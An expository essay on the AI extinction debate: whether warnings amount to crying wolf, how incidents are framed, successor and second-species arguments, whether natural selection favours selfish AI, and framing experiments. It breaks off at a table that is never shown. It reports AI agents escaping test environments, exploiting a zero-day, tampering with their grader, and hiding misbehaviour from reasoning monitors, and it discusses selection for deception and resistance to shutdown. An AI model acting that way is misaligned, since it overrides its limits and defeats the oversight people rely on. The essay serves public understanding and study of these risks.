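# Alarmist framing in the debate about AI risk, and whether it amounts to crying wolf

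## What the charge of crying wolf means

Since about 2023, people have argued in public over how to talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some researchers, company heads and campaigners warn that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world away from humans. Philosophers call such a danger an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and the unsolved problem of alignment, which is to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Critics say these warnings are alarmist, or stronger than the evidence supports. Some critics accuse the warners of crying wolf, as in Aesop's fable.

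The warnings go back further (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014), but four moments supply most of what people now argue about:

- March 2023: Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
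- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined several hundred scientists and others in signing the one sentence printed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it begins, and it ends "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war."
- 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
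- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade"; an "online panic" followed, in the phrase of Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Who is arguing

There are roughly four camps, and several people stand in two of them.

People who warn of extinction disagree widely about how likely it is. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies today's AI, has put the chance at 10 to 20%, according to Axios.

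Other critics of the industry want attention on the harm AI does now, and many of them make the distraction claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from this harm. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the AI companies to the American cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953. The cigarette makers held off regulation by calling for more research, and in his account the AI companies do it by flooding the debate with future risks.

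A third group expects AI to be a slower and more ordinary technology, with effects that spread as firms, laws and habits adjust. James Lewis comes close to this position in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Lewis treats AI as the latest phase of the automation that began in the eighteenth century. He argues that it will eliminate some jobs but create more, and that the hard problem is how to share the wealth.

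Finally, some people take the warnings for marketing or, in the harshest version, a hoax. They reason that a company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the mild form of the case, that a warning of extinction can double as a pitch, which leaves open that the person giving it is sincere. Ioan Marc Jones goes further in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that publicizes a technology by exaggerating its power. He also belongs to the present-harms camp, since he fears that people will come to see existential risk as a mask for everyday harms such as copyright theft.

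In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks the industry has set the terms of the whole debate. He writes that the real counter-argument to people who warn about AI concerns "the framing", not the probabilities they give.

### One incident, three frames

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard definition used in communication research. To frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. Entman's example was American news reports during the Cold War, which picked out civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and favoured American support for the other side.

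Changing the frame can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain result, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the psychologists described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72% of subjects preferred it, compared with 22% when they described it as 400 people dead.

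An incident from July 2026 shows the same thing happening to AI. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, the models reached the servers of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within a few months, writers had told this story in at least three ways.

Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, described the incident as a technical fault. He wrote that the agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) "were not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server. In his account, the remedy is better restrictions and calmer reporting.

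Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, present the OpenAI incident as the company's responsibility. They object to the word "rogue" because it draws investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the decisions of the managers who set up the test. They warn that an investigator who accepts the word may end up building OpenAI's defence for it. This framing is not tied to one political side. Dmitri Bolt (2026), writing on a conservative news site, also put human error at the centre in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure*.

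Harry Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, described the incident as a machine escaping human control. He reported that observers saw it as the first real case of something researchers had long feared, and that many called it a "warning shot". On this account, the remedy is to learn how to control such systems before one gets into a hospital or a power grid.

All three accounts could be true. Engineers may have left a gap, managers may be responsible for it, and the software may still have done something nobody intended. The writers disagree about which cause matters and who should act.

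Facts can still count against a frame. Higgins denies that "hacking" is the right word for what the agents did. But Matt Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, reported that Anthropic, which found similar incidents in its own tests that month, distinguished them from OpenAI's case. Anthropic said its own models got out because people failed to seal the test, whereas OpenAI's exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. If Anthropic is right, "not properly restricted" leaves out much of what OpenAI's models did. The headline of David Zimmermann (2026), *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*, has the opposite fault, because "escapes" implies that Anthropic's test was sealed when it was not.

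### The successor frame and the threat frame

Two frames matter most in warnings about advanced AI. The successor frame describes AI as a new species or the next stage of evolution, which may displace humans. The threat frame describes AI as something that could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

The pause letter contains both the successor frame and the threat frame. Its signatories asked four questions. The first two were whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and whether to automate away all the jobs, which are worries that the present-harms camp shares. The third, whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", uses the successor frame. The last, whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization", uses the threat frame.

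The extinction statement of May 2023 uses only the threat frame. It doesn't mention minds or species, and it lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which nobody regards as successors to humanity. The organisers deliberately kept it short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. A person can therefore accept the threat frame and reject the successor frame. The reverse is also possible, since someone may regard AI as humanity's successor and welcome it.

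### The lie and the honest mistake

In the fable, a shepherd boy keeps tricking the villagers by shouting that a wolf is attacking his flock. When a real wolf comes, they take his shouts for another trick, and the wolf eats the sheep.

In the fable, the boy who cries wolf is lying, and the moral of the Greek version is that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. People now also use the phrase for any alarm that isn't followed by harm, even one raised in good faith. Later events can show that an alarm was mistaken, but they cannot settle whether the speaker lied, because that depends on what the speaker believed at the time.

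Critics of AI warnings use both senses, often without saying which. Jones alleges bad faith when he writes of "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the extinction claim as firmly as Jones does. But he treats Coxon as a credible witness to what people inside the companies think, and sees good reason to believe that at least some companies are sincere. Ball, whose view falls between theirs, thinks the industry cultivated a myth and now seems to believe it.

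The honest sense can be applied strictly only to a warning with a date, because a false alarm is a warning of an event that does not occur in the stated place and time. The pause letter and the extinction statement give no date. The letter was also a request rather than a forecast. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wanted a pause in training models larger than GPT-4, not a ban on AI research in general or on products already for sale. Companies have since trained far stronger models and humanity is still here, but this does not falsify anything the signatories wrote. Critics can reasonably find this frustrating, because people who give a warning with no date can always say that the event is still to come.

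A warning stated as a probability is also hard to judge by its outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. If humanity survives to 2036, that alone will not show that he was wrong, because an estimate near 10% still makes survival the more likely outcome.

### Two accusations

People who say that AI warners cry wolf may be making either of two accusations, and these need different evidence.

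One version of the charge is that every new technology has frightened people and the fears have always proved unfounded. Lewis makes this argument without qualification in an essay for CSIS, where he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that every one of them was wrong. He lists a 1964 forecast of an age of famine, claims from the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people (it now holds 8 billion), and a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time (Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years).

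This argument about AI is weaker than it looks. The pandemic warning was wrong about the pandemic's size but right that one would happen, and few people would now call it a groundless panic. Many of the fears on the list have nothing to do with a new technology. Where people did fear a technology, they mostly feared something much smaller than extinction. Victorian doctors, for example, worried that the jolting of trains would drive passengers mad. Lewis also accepts that nuclear weapons posed a real existential threat, so his own history includes one technology that deserved the fear. Whether AI is a second depends on what AI can do, which we can't learn from a list of other people's mistakes. The list does support some initial scepticism towards anyone who announces a catastrophe.

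The other, narrower accusation is that these particular people have already been wrong. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holds that most predictions by people who work in AI have failed, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. This charge is more serious because a forecaster's record is evidence about the next forecast, but it requires a record with names, dates and exact words. Jones offers a looser one. He counts warnings about lost jobs and loss of control, says none has come true, and adds Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's promise of a man on Mars. Those two promises are relevant because they show that technology executives overestimate what technology will do, but they were boasts rather than alarms. Whether the warning about loss of control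 has failed depends partly on how one frames the events of July 2026, which the observers in Booth's report saw as the first time it came true.

### Truth, persuasion and trust

People in the dispute keep asking whether the warning is true, whether it persuades anyone, and how much trust is lost if nothing happens. They easily slip from one question to another, but an answer to one seldom answers the others.

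The public response to a warning about AI can depend heavily on things other than whether the warning is true. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI a year later. Fortune (2026) contrasts the weak public response to those departures with the response to Coxon, whose post drew over 110 million views. Yet, as Ball points out, Coxon's claims were not new. Fortune attributes the difference to timing: in 2023 there was no public backlash against AI for a warning to build on, and data centres were not yet a political issue. Opposition to data centres has no bearing on whether superintelligence would kill people. But timing may not fully explain the difference, since AI systems had also become much more capable, and some of the new listeners may have been responding to evidence.

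People can also lose trust in a warning that was true. In the 1990s programmers warned that software which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. They were right about the fault, and they persuaded governments and companies to spend heavily on repairs. Little broke, and many people now remember the millennium bug as a panic over nothing, in large part because the repairs worked.

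In the AI debate, critics often assert a loss of trust without measuring it. Jones writes that the public no longer knows what to believe and grows more suspicious with each inflated claim, but cites no survey. Coxon drew a large audience after years of similar warnings, which suggests that the public has not stopped listening, although people can read a warning without believing it.

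## AI as humanity's evolutionary successor

The idea that machines will succeed humans is older than the computer. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published an article called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" and that man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought machines would probably treat people kindly, because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. But he ended by calling for war to the death on every machine, and it is hard to tell how much of the article he meant.

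The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made a similar prediction on BBC television in 1964, more cheerfully. He called the computers of the day morons but expected their descendants to outthink the people who made them. He thought biological evolution was nearly over and a much faster mechanical evolution was beginning. Modern humans had replaced the Neanderthals, and he said people should feel privileged to be a stepping stone in turn. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the world as children normally do.

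The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that many predictions that AI will succeed humanity rely on an outdated picture of evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step. Natural selection has no such direction. It produced tapeworms as well as humans, so the history of life doesn't show that something cleverer than humans must come next.

### The second species argument

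The modern argument doesn't need a ladder. It compares humans with the animals they already dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it the gorilla problem. The survival of gorillas now depends on humans, whose ancestors parted from theirs about 10 million years ago, and Russell asks whether people can keep their own supremacy in a world with much more intelligent machines. A fuller version appears in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 page by Katja Grace and others at a group that studies the future of AI:

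1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with better abilities appears, it will take control of the future away from humans, and most of the future's value will disappear.
3. AI will become that species.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Grace and her co-authors quote, says he uses this argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. In his words, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He also calls the argument "very far from airtight logic", and each step has a gap.

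Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, but humans may not owe this dominance to intelligence in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts lists several doubts, including that elephants are far cleverer than moths without obviously dominating them, and that calculators are better than anyone at arithmetic but have no power over people. The most serious doubt is that humans owe their position less to individual cleverness than to language, writing and tools, which let each generation build on the last. For most of their history, humans had much the same brains as now but were an uncommon animal.

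If that is right, a machine cleverer than every individual human would not automatically dominate humanity. But AI systems can also pool knowledge, perhaps better than humans do. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that a person can keep up 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while AI systems could coordinate with thousands or millions of others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report that it had already run roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. The argument still holds if it is amended so that dominance goes to whoever can accumulate knowledge and act together on the largest scale. It then matters whether AI systems would act together against people or on people's instructions, which the original argument does not address.

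The argument that humans would lose control to more capable AI also assumes that the two would have conflicting aims. Humans usually harm gorillas because they want the forest for something else, not out of hostility. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that two species will have conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it. The philosopher Richard Ngo's version includes the condition "If they don't want to obey us". The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether these conditions hold. The further claim that the future would lose most of its value is a moral judgement, which some people reject outright.

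People design AI systems, train them and decide which ones will have descendants. Gorillas evolved alongside humans and did none of this, so the relationship between people and AI may be more like the one between people and dogs than the one between gorillas and humans. But developers shape an AI system's aims by training it, looking at how it behaves and training it again, rather than by writing them line by line, and they may misjudge what they have made. Having made a system also doesn't guarantee that they can switch it off. Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity", and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, as a superintelligent machine also could.

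In the claim that AI could become the most capable "species", the word "species" is more doubtful than "capable". A species is a population with a common line of descent, whereas present-day AI is a collection of competing products. The engineer Eric Drexler observes that a single system may consist of dozens of models that start up for one short task and then stop. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry uses this observation to argue that such systems lack the unity people imagine in a rival. Machines could therefore surpass people at every mental task without being a single rival.

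The gorilla comparison gives a reason not to rely on the goodwill of something more capable than oneself, but it does not show that AI would lack goodwill. To argue that it would, some writers appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal, while Hendrycks appeals to evolution.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement of May 2023, and he published his paper two months before it. He argues that nobody has to build a selfish AI on purpose, because competition will select for selfishness anyway. Natural selection doesn't require DNA. It requires only the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

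- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: each generation resembles the one before it.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI development appears to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Agents vary because armies, companies and private users want different ones. Traits are retained because developers adapt old models, reuse training data and copy their rivals' designs. Fitness differs because customers adopt some systems and abandon others. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Chrome spread because people preferred it, while Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

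He also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how selection changes any trait. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes it out in a form that amounts to this:

change in the average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) ÷ average fitness + change in transmission

Fitness here means the number of copies a variant leaves. The covariance, Cov, is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The last term covers any change between a parent and its copies. The equation has no terms specific to biology, which is why Hendrycks thinks he can apply it to software.

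He then has to show that selfish traits leave more copies, which he does with a story about companies. Firms hand more and more decisions to AI agents, because agents are cheaper and faster than staff and any firm that refuses loses business. They remove human checks that seem to slow things down. Some firms replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives their agents more options and makes them more successful. Agents that are awkward to switch off stay in service longer, and agents that acquire money and influence serve their owners better. Rivals copy whatever works, and a careful developer can't stop this alone, because less careful ones will win its customers.

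Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already leads developers to trade safety for performance. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, but later systems learned on their own, and their makers understand them much less well.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, to mean any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. A liver fluke is selfish in this sense, and so, he writes, is a program that automates somebody's job. This definition lets him avoid attributing malice to machines, but it also makes his conclusion easier to reach. Addictive apps are selfish by this definition, yet they fall far short of a loss of human control over the future. In an appendix, he contrasts his view, in which evolutionary forces "erode us", with accounts in which one fanatical machine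 destroys everybody.

### Breeders and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, but object that these conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. In the wild, wolves that survive and breed pass on their traits, and selfishness usually helps them do so. People breed dogs for the traits they want, and owners often kill a dog that bites or prevent it from breeding. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, the kind that shaped wolves.

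Suppose half of all AI agents have some selfish trait, and buyers make three copies of each docile agent for every copy of a selfish one. The selfish share then falls from a half to a quarter in one round. In the Price equation, the covariance between the trait and the number of copies is negative, so selection is removing the trait. Lewontin's conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but not that selfishness will be one of them.

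Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and say it "goes feral" if it escapes that control. AI systems are domesticated by this test, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. AI evolution is also less Darwinian than biological evolution because engineers make large planned changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and companies borrow from each other so freely that their systems don't have clearly separate lines of descent.

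Hendrycks anticipated part of this in his appendix. He argues that competition leaves people in a market no real choice but to select whatever keeps them in business, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer while companies competed. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well.

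The aviation example only partly supports Boudry and Friederich's argument. Passengers notice crashes, and an airline that has one loses customers. Hendrycks compares AI with firms that pollute, whose customers benefit while other people suffer the harm. Competition does much less to prevent harm of that kind. Which comparison fits probably depends on the danger. Boudry and Friederich also do not claim that domestication makes a thing safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing while fully controlling their reproduction.

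The evidence so far is ambiguous, since both sides can cite the same behaviour. Chatbots tend to flatter their users. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which sides with Boudry and Friederich, treats this sycophancy as a sign that AI is becoming submissive, the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks had listed it among the traits he feared, because a system that merely appears useful can spread while harming its users.

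### Selection when the breeder can be fooled

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the dispute in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral animals, but they find the comparison with farm animals falsely reassuring. They argue that selecting cattle for milk doesn't affect whether farmers can control them, while selecting AI for cognitive ability shrinks the advantage that lets people stay in control.

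Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become vastly better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He also addresses the objection that thousands of hobbyists and companies can now copy and modify openly available models. He argues that these people are still breeders, even if there are many of them and their tastes differ. Medieval farmers bred their crops that way too. The chess example is weak, though, because a chess program can only play chess, while the systems that worry Müller and his co-authors write software and use the internet.

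Harris makes a better rejoinder, because he grants Boudry and Friederich their main premise. In his model, AI systems design their own successors, but humans decide which successors get computing power, so humans control reproduction completely. He first shows that, without further assumptions, fitness need not rise under selection and can even fall towards zero. He then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some chance of founding a line of exact copies, and proves that fitness approaches the highest value the systems can reach. Finally, he supposes that a system's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success in deceiving the people who evaluate it. Selection then favours both, so humans can control reproduction completely and still end up with deceptive systems, because they are selecting on how useful the systems appear.

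Harris recommends using objective tests rather than human judgement to decide which systems reproduce. His model is simple, as he acknowledges. Its systems do not communicate with each other or adjust to what humans do, and its result depends on deception increasing fitness. Boudry denies that deception does so, because companies retrain models that deceive people, but companies can retrain only the models they catch. In a 2025 experiment described by Lo and Zhao, Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour and continued it.

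According to Lo and Zhao, much of the activity of roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Boudry can fairly say that this was not evolution in the wild, since people had set the task and no lineage of selfish machines had built up over generations. He also argues that what looks like deception in today's models is imitation of human text, not driven by any interest of the model's own. But the argument from deceived breeders requires only that misleading behaviour earn a better grade, whether or not the machine has interests.

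Lo and Zhao of MIT return to Butler's hope that machines that depend on people would be kind to them. In their model, an AI system that helps people spends resources it could have used to copy itself. If all AI systems benefit from a thriving human population, those that don't help get the same benefit without spending those resources, so dependence alone isn't enough to keep AI systems kind. Kindness survives if systems sometimes fail in large numbers and people preferentially restore the ones that helped them, which makes helping a kind of insurance. This stops working if people are bad at telling which systems helped, or if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves. It may also weaken because judging AI systems takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. The model is mathematical and has no measurements behind it, but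 it suggests that Butler's hope depends on conditions that more autonomous AI would weaken.

Boudry and Friederich agree with the opposing camp that feral AI, which would copy itself and compete for resources without supervision, would pose a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing it. He expects an arms race in which domesticated AI hunts down the feral kind, and reassures readers that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. In a footnote he mentions the exception that the second species argument rests on: humans drove many large animals extinct. Boudry answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people, which is a reasonable hope as long as the domesticated systems are reliable.

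How close anyone is to the feral case remains open. Müller and his co-authors think research is getting closer to it. Boudry disagrees, and says that even in the self-improving coding agents they cite, humans still set the tests that decide which versions survive. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against irreversible harm. Boudry responds that the same principle has held back nuclear power and vaccines, and that people have died as a result. Neither side offers a measurement, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystem without one.

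Hendrycks's title therefore claims more than his argument supports. He has shown that competition could favour dangerous traits if buyers and regulators fail to notice them or don't suffer the consequences, but not that selection does this by default. Boudry and Friederich reply that superintelligent machines would direct their own evolution rather than submit to blind selection. Their reply rules out natural selection as the cause of the danger, but humans would have no more control over such machines than over ones shaped by selection.

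### People who welcome a successor

Some people believe this prediction and welcome it. Daniel Faggella, an American businessman who organises events on the subject, speaks of a "worthy successor", meaning an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Hendrycks collects similar remarks from prominent technologists. The physicist Max Tegmark recounted a debate in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans will not remain the crown of creation and that this is all right. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, expects superhuman AI to be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad".

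People who welcome AI as humanity's successor share much of their forecast with those who fear replacement. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, quotes Szathmáry warning of a "major transition" in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Someone who looks forward to that transition could make the same prediction. A reader who accepts the successor frame still has to decide whether to resist the predicted outcome.

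Hendrycks thinks the enthusiasts confuse evolution with progress. Humans evolved a taste for too much sugar and a tendency to favour their own kin, and unrestrained competition among machines could be as wasteful and cruel for the machines as for anyone else. He adds that even somebody who wants AI to fill the cosmos has little reason to hurry, because he estimates that delay would lose at most a few galaxies a year, while a botched start could lose everything.

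Others expect a merger. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested that humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they fused into the ancestor of complex cells. They regard the idea as speculative. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" in the same 2017 piece where he predicted conflict between two species.

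In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain the appeal of successionism, his name for the view that AI should replace humanity, without judging whether it is true. He argues that ideas can spread because they relieve a tension in the people who hold them. People who build AI know the arguments that their work is dangerous, but they want to see themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will outdo them, dread a catastrophe, fear ending up on the losing side of history, and believe from long experience that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all of these tensions by letting them see their work as heroic and humanity's replacement as progress.

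The case for AI as humanity's successor draws on ideas that were already in circulation. One is contempt for humans, as when Faggella calls a future with "dumb apes forever" a poor ending for life on earth. Another is the extension of moral concern beyond humans, which makes loyalty to one's own species a prejudice like racism. A third is Moravec's description of machines as our children. Sutton also uses this comparison when he says that people guide and teach their children but do not control them as machines. A fourth is the belief that AI will inevitably succeed us. Kulveit thinks people combine and rework such ideas until some version catches on, without anyone having to plan it.

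The account is plausible, but Kulveit gives no data. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to AI development, which a survey could check. One reader objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he has partly similar worries about the "doom memeplex", his term for a cluster of mutually supporting ideas about catastrophe. The objection seems right. People who fear extinction can also see themselves as heroes, and neither kind of comfort is evidence of whether AI will replace people.

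### Tools and social technologies

The simplest alternative is to describe AI as a tool. A tool has an owner and an assigned purpose, so if it does harm, people look for whoever misused it or made it badly. Boudry leans this way when he writes that today's systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and that without a request they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". He thinks the word "goal" misleads people because it covers both an animal's lasting drives and a program's narrow target.

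Another alternative treats AI as a social technology rather than a simple tool or a rival mind. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models resemble writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered. On this view, the problems to expect are those that followed these earlier inventions, such as lost livelihoods and conflict over who controls information, and the remedies are new institutions.

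The tool frame describes an idle chatbot well. It works less well for an agent that carries out a task in a way nobody asked for, as happened in July 2026, although OpenAI had set the task. The successor frame has the opposite weakness, since it can make companies' decisions look like a force of nature. Hendrycks mostly avoids this by blaming competition among firms and armies and proposing regulation, which fits the social-technology frame equally well.

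### Does the wording change minds?

Critics often say that humanlike language misleads the public about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, between January and May 2026. They kept 815 of 900 responses, dropping everyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test.

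Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of seven or eight pages and answered questions again. The researchers made the packets from published articles about two technologies, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and recommendation systems (which choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube). They wrote two versions of each packet, with the same facts but different wording. In one version, for instance, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet.

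The questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers analysed the 13 resulting outcomes using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the answers are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can produce evidence that an effect is absent.

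For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between humanlike and plain wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. The evidence for language models alone was weaker. It favoured no difference on seven outcomes, weakly favoured an effect on one, and was inconclusive on the rest, including the question about losing control, which matters most for this debate.

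Readers of the Doomsday packet came away with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less faith in safety testing (about 37). The second result is less secure, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The packet did not clearly shift opinion about losing control. Its readers also seemed to describe AI in more humanlike terms in their own writing afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they print, 2.671, is smaller than another they call weak.

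The researchers conclude that any immediate effect of humanlike wording is modest. They don't rule out that the effect could build up over years of exposure, or that small effects could matter across a very large audience. Their participants differed from the American public in age and education.

This weakens the general complaint that verbs such as "think" quickly distort people's views of AI. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of calling AI a new species. Hou and colleagues changed the style of a text and kept its claims fixed, whereas someone who calls AI humanity's successor is usually claiming that machines will compete with people and win. The Doomsday packet shows that claims about danger can change readers' views in one sitting, but its text differed from the others in too many ways to attribute the effect to any one word or image. To isolate the effect of the species language,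 researchers would have to give two groups the same forecast of very capable AI, use "species" and "successor" in only one version, and ask both groups how likely the danger is and who should address it.

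## How extinction warnings affect opinion and policy debate

Critics complain that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI does now, and also that the public has stopped believing them. These complaints partly conflict, since a warning that nobody believes won't distract many people, though it could still take up a parliament's time. Researchers have tested the effect on individual readers fairly well but know much less about the effect on budgets and laws.

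### Worry about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 and preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

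In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not differ between groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, or how significant each outcome would be if it happened.

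The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

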